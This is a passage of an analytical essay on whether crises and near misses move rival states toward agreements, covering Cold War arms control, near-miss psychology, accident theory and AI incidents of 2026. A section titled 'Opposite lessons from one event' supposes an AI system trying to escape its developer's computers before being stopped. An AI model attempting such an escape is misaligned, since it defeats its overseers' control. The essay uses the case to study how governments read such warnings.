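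The world had already seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, so ignorance of the danger can't explain this failure. Soviet leaders had good reason to fear the bomb, but they feared it in American hands, and the surest protection was to build their own.

The Geneva conference on surprise attack in 1958 failed even sooner. Experts from ten NATO and Warsaw Pact countries met on 10 November and went home on 18 December without agreeing on an agenda. The chief Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, said that measures against surprise attack were useless without steps towards disarmament, according to a Soviet broadcast transcribed by the CIA (1958). At the end, he accused the West of wanting control posts on Soviet soil to gather military information, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva* reported. He had a point, because posts that might reassure the West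 could also help it plan a surprise attack of its own.

Fred Iklé's RAND memorandum on accidental detonation, written a few weeks before the conference opened, had more effect. In June 1962, the Kennedy administration issued a memorandum on "permissive links" for nuclear weapons in NATO, which were coded locks of the kind Iklé had proposed (The President and the Bomb, *Document Library*). The Cuban crisis was still four months away, so research alone persuaded one government to make its weapons safer. A lock on an American weapon made the United States safer whatever Moscow did, so Washington did not need Soviet consent or any belief about Soviet fears.

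Some agreements also came without an acute crisis. In May 1958 President Eisenhower invited eleven other countries, including the Soviet Union, to negotiate a treaty on Antarctica, where their scientists were already working together. All twelve signed it in December 1959. The treaty bans military bases and nuclear explosions there, and allows its original parties to inspect each other's stations at any time. The Soviet Union accepted these inspections while resisting inspectors at home. It had no missiles or bombers in Antarctica to hide, and neither side gave up a weapon it relied on.

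The nuclear accidents agreement of September 1971 grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had begun in November 1969. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, early discussions showed "a degree of mutual concern" about accidental war, and the delegations set up one group to work on nuclear incidents and another to work on the hotline. Each government promised to keep improving its safeguards against unauthorised use. Each would also tell the other at once about any accident that might cause a nuclear detonation, or any unidentified object on its warning systems, if the event could create a risk of war. The Americans and Soviets were already meeting regularly, which fits Nye's argument that rivals can learn through repetition. But they were also improving a hotline they had built after the Cuban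 missile crisis, so that crisis may have helped.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that an agreement doesn't prove a shared sense of danger. Britain proposed a draft in July 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons that November, and the treaty opened for signature in April 1972 with no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, so its leaders probably wanted the weapons more than they feared them.

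The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 is harder to classify, because many small near misses came before it. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had harassed each other for years, and sometimes collided. In a review of David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart reports that Winkler lists some 250 hostile encounters. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* credits the agreement to two serious collisions, in April 1970 and October 1971. But according to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The first collision could have influenced the Soviet decision to accept, but the second happened almost a year after it.

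A better explanation is the growth of the Soviet navy in the 1960s from a coastal force into one that sailed worldwide. Soviet captains now had as much to lose from a collision as American ones. Naval staffs settled the text in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. In the signal code that the two navies later used, "UY2" means that a ship is preparing missile exercises, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* (2009). Two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo (2012). Relations between the superpowers were also improving in those years, so the agreement may not explain the whole drop.

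### Crises that brought little agreement

On 2 March 1969 about 300 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet border patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. A larger battle followed on 15 March. According to CNA, an American research organisation, Mao had intended a single limited attack to deter the Soviet Union, but Moscow took it as proof that China was becoming more aggressive.

The Soviet Union and China already had a direct line between their capitals during the crisis, but China would not use it. When Kosygin, the Soviet premier, tried to telephone Mao on 21 March, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to put him through. The next day China's foreign ministry replied that such a line was "no longer advantageous", according to the Wilson Center's *Telegram to East German Foreign Ministry from Ambassador to China* (1969).

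For months Moscow hinted at a nuclear attack and then denied considering one. Chinese leaders began to take the threat seriously in August, after the CIA director told reporters that the Soviets had asked their East European allies about striking China's nuclear sites. China ordered people in its major cities to dig shelters. When Kosygin flew to Beijing for talks on 11 September, some Chinese leaders feared his plane would be full of commandos. By October they had left the capital and put China's nuclear forces on full alert, the only time China has done so, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023).

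Border talks opened that month and the immediate danger passed, but the two countries did not settle the border for more than twenty years. Cohen counts Mao among the leaders whom fear made more careful, and CNA concludes that Soviet threats forced China to negotiate. But Chinese leaders feared the Soviet Union, while Soviet leaders feared an invasion by millions of Chinese soldiers and used China's fear to put pressure on it, so neither finding shows a shared sense of danger. A frightened government may also prefer to befriend its rival's enemy. Mao's government turned to the United States for help, and Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972.

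The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were more like accidents. On 9 November 1979, software for simulating a Soviet attack somehow fed its data into the live displays of the American warning system. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, and within eight minutes the warning command concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Three more false alarms followed in May and June 1980. The Pentagon blamed the two June alarms on a 46-cent computer chip, but could not make the chip fail again in tests.

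One of the alarms reached President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in the middle of the night. An assistant told him 2,200 missiles were on their way, and he was a minute from calling Carter when he learned the report was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, but the Arms Control Association gives 3 June 1980.

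The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, saw the first alarm as a shared danger. On 14 November he wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and there should be no errors in such matters. The Pentagon and Brzezinski shaped the reply, which called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the wording insulting. Moscow answered that the Americans had responded to a natural concern with polemics, and in December it invaded Afghanistan.

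The exchange shows that a government can know its rival's fear is real and still fail to make use of it. American officials took Brezhnev's letter as criticism of their competence and defended themselves. They could have used it to start talks, since the 1971 agreement provided for consultations and Soviet warning systems could fail in the same way.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian–American research rocket for a missile. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. Some Western writers have called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear age. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, gives it "3 out of 10" in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch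 That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. Russia was losing prestige in its war in Chechnya, and a Russian newspaper suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the world of his arsenal.

In September 1998 Presidents Yeltsin and Clinton agreed to share information about missile launches. Russia suspended the talks the next spring over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The two governments began to work together again because many people expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000, as their software stored years as two digits, and nobody knew what this would do to missile warning systems. The predicted failure had a fixed date, threatened both countries and was neither government's fault. Eighteen Russian military staff spent almost four weeks in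 Colorado watching for launches alongside American colleagues, according to the Clinton Library's *Joint Data Exchange Center and Shared Early Warnings*.

That success revived plans for a permanent centre in Moscow. In June 2000 the presidents signed the *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (The American Presidency Project, 2000), citing the need to reduce the consequences of a false warning. The centre never opened, because neither government was still afraid enough to settle a dispute over tax and liability. Russia wanted the Americans to pay tax on their equipment and accept liability for the construction work, a Pentagon official explained in a report on Fox News's website (2015).

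On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American aircraft made an emergency landing, and China held its crew of 24 for eleven days. Each government blamed the other. The two countries had signed an agreement on military maritime consultations in January 1998, and the collision led to no new agreement for nearly seven years. A commentary from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that the understandings they have signed since 1998 already contain the mechanisms that made the Soviet agreement work.

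The problem between the American and Chinese militaries may be something other than a lack of agreements. Isaac Kardon writes in Huang, Kardon and Sheehan's *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023) that Beijing has often suspended military contacts to show displeasure and then offered to resume them as a concession. It suspended them in August 2022 and agreed to restore them in November 2023. In between, a Chinese fighter cut in front of an American spy plane over the South China Sea. Anna Ashton, an analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *US and China nearly collide amid communication breakdown*, said that one Chinese rationale for freezing communications in a crisis was that dialogue is incompatible with deterrence. The American and Soviet navies both claimed the right to sail the open ocean. China, by contrast, says that American aircraft should not be watching its coast at all. Rules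 that make the flights safer could therefore look to Beijing like permission to continue them.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, where it damaged property but killed nobody. India took two days to acknowledge the launch and blamed a technical malfunction. It later dismissed three officers and rejected Pakistan's request for a joint investigation. The two countries had already agreed to announce ballistic missile tests, but after the accident they did not extend that agreement to cruise missiles or write new rules for accidental launches.

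### Two quicker responses

An earlier crisis between India and Pakistan was followed by several agreements. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, the two countries kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers facing each other for about ten months. They began a ceasefire in Kashmir in November 2003, agreed in 2004 to set up a hotline between their foreign ministries, and signed agreements on missile tests in 2005 and nuclear accidents in 2007. Cohen argues that these came about because fear changed President Musharraf's policy. But at a summit in Lahore in February 1999, the two governments had already promised to notify each other of missile tests and nuclear accidents, and a war in the mountains of Kashmir a few months later had interrupted the work. The agreements didn't end the rivalry, and the two countries fought for four days in May 2025, as the Institute for Security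 and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) notes.

The fastest response came after a real disaster. A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, the United States, the Soviet Union and dozens of other countries signed a convention that requires governments to report accidents whose radiation could cross a border. The diplomats could start from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in January 1985, after several years of work prompted by the American reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They made reporting accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary, which kept the most sensitive subject out of the negotiations.

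### Counting the cases

A simple count can show how much the choice of cases matters. It covers sixteen cases, fourteen from this section plus the Cuban crisis and the war scare of 1983. Nine began with a crisis, near miss or accident. The other seven are attempts without an acute crisis, including the Antarctic Treaty, the 1971 agreement, the biological weapons treaty and the naval agreement, which all began with a proposal or a negotiation. A case is a success if the same rivals reached an agreement about roughly the same danger within 24 months. That period starts with the crisis or accident or, for an attempt made without a crisis, with the report, conference or formal proposal that began it.

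| Starting point | First agreement on the danger | Months |
|---|---|---|
| **Crises, near misses and accidents** | | |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963 | 8 |
| Sino-Soviet clashes, March 1969 | None for more than 20 years | Over 240 |
| First US false alarm, November 1979 | Hotline upgrade, July 1984 | 56 |
| War scare, November 1983 | Hotline upgrade, July 1984 | 8 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Notification convention, September 1986 | 5 |
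| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Statement on sharing launch data, September 1998 | 43 |
| US–China collision, April 2001 | Military telephone link, February 2008 | 83 |
| India–Pakistan standoff, December 2001 | Ceasefire, November 2003 | 23 |
| India's stray missile, March 2022 | None within 24 months | – |
| **Attempts without an acute crisis** | | |
| Acheson–Lilienthal report, March 1946 | None on international ownership | – |
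| Invitation to Antarctic talks, May 1958 | Antarctic Treaty, December 1959 | 19 |
| Iklé's memorandum, October 1958 | Nuclear accidents agreement, September 1971 | 155 |
| Surprise attack conference, November 1958 | Hotline, June 1963 | 55 |
| US proposal of naval talks, March 1968 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, May 1972 | 50 |
| British draft on biological weapons, July 1969 | Biological Weapons Convention, April 1972 | 33 |
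| Start of SALT, November 1969 | Nuclear accidents agreement, September 1971 | 22 |

With a window of 24 months, the cases fall into the four boxes like this:

| | Agreement | No agreement | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis, near miss or accident | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| No acute crisis | 2 | 5 | 29% |

Cases with a crisis seem to produce agreements more often, but the difference could easily be luck. If the six agreements were spread at random among the sixteen cases, four or more would fall in the crisis row about 45% of the time.

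The result also depends on the window:

| Window | After a crisis | Without one | Cases that become successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 of 9 (33%) | 0 of 7 (0%) | Cuba, 1983, Chernobyl |
| 24 months | 4 of 9 (44%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | India–Pakistan standoff, Antarctica, SALT |
| 36 months | 4 of 9 (44%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | Biological weapons |
| 60 months | 6 of 9 (67%) | 5 of 7 (71%) | False alarms, Norwegian rocket, surprise attack conference, naval talks |

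Crises are clearly ahead at 12 months, barely ahead at 36 and slightly behind at 60. The 60-month figures are provisional, because the window for India's stray missile doesn't close until March 2027. They also count some agreements twice. The hotline counts as a success for both Cuba and the failed conference of 1958, and its 1984 upgrade counts for both the false alarms and the war scare.

Perhaps a crisis makes governments act sooner on things they might have agreed anyway. But a short window also favours crises, because the time is counted from the crisis and leaves out the years a proposal may already have been waiting, as the hotline had. Time counted from a conference or a formal proposal includes nearly all the negotiating.

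Several classifications are debatable too. The 1984 upgrade counts as a success for the war scare, even though talks on it began before the scare. The 2003 ceasefire falls within the 24-month window by a few weeks. In September 1969, Kosygin and Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, discussed a mutual promise not to attack, and counting that as an agreement would raise the crisis rate to 56%. If the 24 months for the naval agreement were counted from the April 1970 collision, the agreement would belong among the near misses and fall outside the limit by about a month.

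Choosing more cases would not remove the selection bias, because nobody has a complete list to choose from. Counting Winkler's 250 or so encounters as separate near misses would reduce the crisis rate to less than 2%. Adding every forgotten report on nuclear danger would also lower the rate in the other row, where three of the seven cases were included because they ended in well-known treaties. Some agreements are missing because governments kept them secret. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a protocol in September 1976 that updated their hotline arrangements, and it may have been entirely secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

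The cases also influenced one another. By 1979 the superpowers had already adopted the easiest measures against accidental war, which left less for a new alarm to prompt. We therefore can't use the list to estimate how much a crisis raises the chance of agreement. But one good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that allows no exceptions. Rivals can agree on limits without an acute crisis, as they did in the Antarctic Treaty. The Sino-Soviet clashes badly frightened leaders on both sides but led to little agreement.

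### What the productive events had in common

Cuba and Chernobyl, the two clearest successes after a crisis or accident, share four features that the failures mostly lack. Anyone who looks for common features after learning how the cases turned out will find some, so these are better treated as a hypothesis to test on new cases.

Both sides saw the Cuban missile crisis and the Chernobyl disaster, and each knew that the other had seen them. Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged letters throughout the missile crisis, and the radiation from Chernobyl crossed borders whether or not Moscow reported it. The Norwegian rocket frightened some Russian officers, but Americans had to rely on Yeltsin's account of it, and he had political reasons to exaggerate.

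Governments also blamed, at least in part, a hazard that threatened both sides. Every country with reactors could imagine its own Chernobyl. After the 2001 collision, by contrast, Washington blamed a reckless pilot and Beijing blamed American spying, so each wanted the other to change its behaviour. Blame also depends on politics. Both superpowers faced the hazard of a faulty warning computer, yet American officials in 1979 took Brezhnev's concern as an accusation. The naval agreement suggests that rivals more easily see a common hazard when either could cause or suffer the next accident.

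The governments involved also survived with enough authority to negotiate. Every case on the list was survivable, so the list cannot show how often people survive a dangerous technology's first clear warning. Since nobody would be left to study a crisis that ended in nuclear war, the list may also make crises look more useful than they are.

Finally, negotiators already had a proposal to work from. In 1962 it was a hotline proposal, in 1986 the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidelines, and in 2001 the Lahore promises. The war scare of 1983 had only this third feature, and the hotline upgrade still went ahead. After the Norwegian rocket, the American and Russian presidents took more than three and a half years to agree in principle to share launch data. Within months they were arguing about Kosovo, and they had to start again.

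## What people and organisations learn from near misses

After the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, a Russian officer could have worried that a research rocket had set off a nuclear alert, or been reassured that nobody fired a missile. Most near misses allow both readings, because something went wrong but no disaster followed. If people usually choose the reassuring one, near misses will seldom give rivals a shared sense of danger, even when both sides know about them.

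### Experiments with spacecraft and storms

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have run many of the experiments on how people learn from near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, but rated the manager who failed clearly differently.

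In a second set of experiments, participants ran the daily operations of a simulated vehicle that might damage its wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group took more risks. Its members felt less threatened by possible damage, though they did not necessarily think it had become less likely.

A later study by the same researchers looked at hurricanes. About 100 MBA students and other people with an interest in risk decided whether to buy flood insurance for a new house, according to ASIS International's *Prior near misses make people overconfident in emergency situations* (2011). One group heard nothing about earlier near misses, another heard about one the year before, and the third heard about near misses over three seasons. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports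 that people with a prior near miss bought less insurance and were less willing to evacuate. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters responded the same way as the general public.

The way people describe a near miss can reverse its effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested decisions about evacuating for a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. A storm that leaves a house untouched encourages the first interpretation, while one that drops a tree on an empty car outside encourages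 the second.

Near misses can make people slightly more cautious rather than more confident. In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) pooled seven experiments in which 841 undergraduates repeatedly chose a house on a simulated map. Two of the three villages paid more in a normal round but suffered occasional disasters, and the players knew the odds. When a disaster struck a player's own house, the chance that the player moved on the next turn rose by 45 to 53 percentage points. When it struck the neighbours instead, which was a near miss for the player, the chance rose by 8 to 14 points. A disaster in another village had no measurable effect. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, therefore overstates the evidence when it calls the research "unequivocal" that people are more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

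The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Players on the map could see blackened houses around their own, so their experience was close to a disaster that almost happened. Their caution was also rather limited. Of the 474 players who moved after their first direct hit, 185 chose another house in the same village, where the risk was the same. Disasters struck 261 players at least three times, so any of them who had fled to the safe village must have gone back.

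Evidence from real storms is mixed too. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. In a study Dillon cites, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the wasted trip played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave again when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

### From students to heads of government

None of these participants was responsible for a country or faced a rival who might exploit their caution. A president has much more to lose than a student making decisions about an imaginary house, and has advisers who can point out a mistake. But expertise did not protect the risk specialists from making mistakes. And like most of the participants, a president usually learns about a near miss from a short account after the danger has passed.

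The map experiment fits the earlier suggestion that Cohen and Pelopidas are describing different people. Khrushchev in October 1962 was in danger himself, like a player waiting to see whether his own house would burn, while an official who reads about a rival's faulty computer chip may treat it as someone else's problem.

Governments also decide in groups, and Dillon points out that researchers do not yet know which interpretation prevails when people who have drawn different lessons from near misses discuss them. The experiments therefore cannot be used to predict what a cabinet with one alarmed minister and several relieved ones will do.

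### What organisations do with their own accidents

Insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank on most flights without destroying a shuttle, and NASA managers gradually came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece struck Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The engineering magazine Design World quotes the board that investigated: "NASA had conflicting goals of cost, schedule, and safety. Safety lost out." Peter Madsen and other researchers who later worked with NASA found that its staff were better at recognising near misses when a project seemed important and leaders stressed safety.

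Nuclear weapons should be a favourable case for learning, because everyone involved knows what an accident could do. The political scientist Scott Sagan chose to study them for that reason in *The Limits of Safety*. In American military archives, he found a long series of near-catastrophes with weapons, bombers and warning systems, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis.

On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a military building in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the wrong alarm ring, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida, because someone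 was running a test tape of a simulated attack when a satellite came over the horizon.

Extra safeguards could also create new dangers. In the 1960s an American bomber regularly circled the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact with the base was due to a Soviet attack or a broken circuit. In January 1968 the bomber on that mission caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base, with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar station, it might have caused the kind of false alarm the flights were meant to prevent.

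Sagan thought several things kept the military from learning as much as it could have from such events. Their causes were often unclear, so a commander could choose the explanation that did the least damage to the command. Operators who reported mistakes risked punishment, and the superiors who received the reports risked their careers. Strong loyalty within a unit made it easier to keep quiet. Secrecy stopped people who heard about an accident from telling others who ran the same equipment elsewhere. Blame also hinders learning in civilian life, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), because disputes over liability can obscure what contributed to an accident.

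Officials could also describe a failure as a success without lying. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, they pointed out that people had caught the computers' errors, but left out how far the alarms had gone first. Sometimes the public and private accounts differed more sharply. In January 1961 a bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. The Air Force told the public there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. Two years later Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, privately told officials that only "the slightest margin of chance" had prevented one.

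The official record of accidents with nuclear weapons is still unreliable. The Pentagon's list contains errors and omits important events, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Can't Trust Gov. Figures About Nuke Close Calls* (2023), which says there may have been hundreds more. Ten years earlier, Sagan complained in *On the Brink* that American nuclear policy too often seemed to assume that accidents would not happen.

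### The high-reliability reply

Sagan was testing two theories of accidents. The first, *high-reliability theory*, came from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied how aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations did dangerous work with so few serious accidents. They credited leaders who put safety first, backup systems, crews who may act on a problem without waiting for permission, and constant practice. The second, *normal accident theory*, came from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some systems are so complex, and leave so little time to intervene, that they will eventually have a serious accident however well they are managed. Sagan concluded that the nuclear weapons record fitted Perrow's theory better.

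La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had made a straw man of the Berkeley research, which described how certain organisations kept accidents very rare and never claimed that any organisation could eliminate them. A defender of the theory can add that the American military has handled tens of thousands of weapons over decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. It also stopped its routine flights of nuclear-armed bombers straight after the crash in Greenland, which suggests that it learned from the accident.

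Asking whether the same failure happens twice is more useful than counting near misses, which cannot settle this argument because each involved one safeguard that failed and another that held. At Volk Field, a high-reliability theorist can point to the officer in the car and Perrow can point to the wiring. In 1979 simulated data set off a false warning much as the test tape had in 1962, which counts against the high-reliability view. The end of the bomber patrols supports that view, but the crash had scattered plutonium on the territory of Denmark, an ally that did not allow nuclear weapons there, and the Air Force could hardly hide it. The military seems to have learned more readily from an accident that outsiders could see.

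Civil aviation is a better example for the high-reliability side. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA airliner flew into the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the American aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting scheme and asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run it. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes the lessons. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

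The aviation reporting scheme addresses blame and secrecy, the two obstacles Sagan emphasised, and it works among competing companies. *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (Shrishak, 2023) proposes learning from aviation in reporting AI near misses. Existing catalogues of AI incidents depend on press reports, and journalists are less likely to hear of an accident that somebody prevented.

Airlines, though, share a regulator, and all lose passengers when one of them has a crash. Two rival governments have no regulator above them, and each may gain from the other's embarrassment. Aviation therefore shows that competitors can learn from one another's near misses when rules protect those who report them, but it does not show that rival states will agree to such rules.

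### Opposite lessons from one event

Even careful observers with the same information can draw opposite conclusions. In a hypothetical example, two governments both start out thinking there is a 10% chance that developers' control of their AI systems is fragile and a 90% chance that it is robust. An AI system then tries to escape from its developer's computers, and the developer stops it.

The first government asks how likely it was that such an event would happen at all. If control is fragile, it expects a stopped escape in a given year with a probability of 25%. If control is robust, the probability is only 5%, mainly because well-controlled systems seldom try. Its new belief that control is fragile is

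(0.10 × 0.25) ÷ (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.025 ÷ 0.070, or about 36%.

The second government takes the attempt for granted and asks only whether the developer stopped it. Developers stop 50% of attempts if control is fragile and 95% if it is robust. Its new belief is

(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.050 ÷ 0.905, or about 5.5%.

One government is now more than three times as worried as before, and the other is only about half as worried. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but the second left out the fact that an attempt happened at all. If developers stop half of all attempts when control is fragile, and a stopped attempt has a yearly probability of 25%, then an attempt of any kind must have a probability of 50%. If they stop 95% of attempts when control is robust, and a stopped attempt has a yearly probability of 5%, the probability of any attempt is about 5.3% (0.05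 ÷ 0.95).

| Evidence the government uses | Probability if fragile | Probability if robust | Belief that control is fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 10% |
| An attempt took place | 50% | 5.3% | 51% |
| An attempt took place and failed | 25% | 5% | 36% |
| The attempt failed, taking the attempt for granted | 50% | 95% | 5.5% |

A government that first hears of the attempt should raise its estimate to 51%, then lower it to 36% on learning that the attempt failed. The failure is reassuring, but the estimate should still be higher than it was before the government heard of the attempt. The same reasoning applies to Petrov's false alarm. A Soviet official could take comfort from Petrov's judgement and forget to ask how often the satellites would report missiles that did not exist.

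If testers had deliberately provoked the system into trying to escape, the attempt would be weak evidence of how often such systems try on their own, and it would be right to consider only the result. The two governments may therefore disagree because they have different beliefs about what caused the attempt, and better information could help them agree.

Until it does, watching the same event will not be enough. In the earlier payoff example, each government restrained itself only if it was more than 70% sure that its rival would too. Suppose the first government sees a 35% chance that its rival drew the comforting lesson and will therefore race. It can then be at most 65% sure of the rival's restraint, so it will also race, despite its alarm.

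### What makes the cautious reading more likely

A published account can supply what the second government left out if it includes how the attempt began and how many others there have been, as well as the fact that this one failed. Governments and companies are tempted to publish only the failure, because it is reassuring. The account also has to reach people who work for competitors. United's warning in 1974 was accurate, but the TWA crew never received it.

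An account of a near miss should make the part luck played easy to see, because people who think a disaster almost happened take more precautions. Luck also affects the calculation. If the escape failed only because of a power cut that would have stopped it whether control was fragile or robust, the failure is no evidence of good control. The first government should then stay at 51% instead of coming down to 36%, and the second at 10% instead of falling to 5.5%. But blaming everything on luck might backfire, since according to Cohen fear has little effect when people feel they have no control.

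An organisation that has had a near miss is badly placed to judge how lucky it was, because its staff want to protect their reputations and its critics have reasons to exaggerate. An outside investigation can judge better. The board that examined the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, for example, blamed NASA's priorities as well as the foam that hit the wing. When a near miss involves rivals, both governments must also trust the investigators. After an Indian missile strayed into Pakistan in 2022, India refused a joint investigation, so Pakistan had to rely on India's word about the cause. India also dismissed three officers, which gave others a reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes.

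## The AI incidents of 2026 and the US–China incident channel

The United States and China first agreed on an AI danger without a crisis or known near miss to prompt them. In May 2024 their officials met in Geneva for the first intergovernmental talks on AI and discussed military risks, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. On 16 November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Lonergan.

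That agreement fits the window view. Officials had spent more than a year on the wording, and the two leaders had a last summit before Biden left office. But the agreement required little of them, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. A defender of the fear view can reply that rivals don't need to be frightened to promise something they already intend to do. The statement also dealt with what commanders might delegate to AI, not with systems that might escape their operators. Loss of control was already a familiar subject in writing, for instance in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that predates the incidents of 2026.

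### From Claude Mythos to the Beijing summit

In spring 2026 Anthropic's new model Claude Mythos caused alarm because it was good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave it to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The alarm was mostly about misuse, since people could use such a model to break into software as well as to repair it. Chinese officials also had reason to worry that the American government might use such a model against China.

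Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo talks about developing and governing the technology for the benefit of humanity but does not name Mythos or any particular danger.

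The American account was even less detailed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft and the return of American poultry to the Chinese market, but does not mention AI. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that in May the leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it. Mythos may have made them more willing to talk, but their public statements contain no evidence of this.

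### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

The closest thing to an AI near miss between the two countries happened that same spring, during the American war with Iran. It became public only on 18 September, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Schuler (2026) explains in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format seems to have made the finding look as if it had been checked in the usual way.

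The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

The story's only sources are four unnamed people, and only two of them described the preparations for boarding. One of the four said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's requests for comment, and US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, gave AFP no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Huxiu reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that they were not aware of the situation. Neither government has therefore publicly confirmed the incident.

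If the account is right, this was a near miss, but war was probably not as close as the source suggested. A collision near Hainan in 2001 killed a Chinese pilot without leading to war. American intelligence also made a similar mistake in 1993, long before chatbots, when the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none, and the dispute ended. But that inspection followed weeks of diplomacy, whereas the boarding party in 2026 might have met a frightened crew in the middle of a war.

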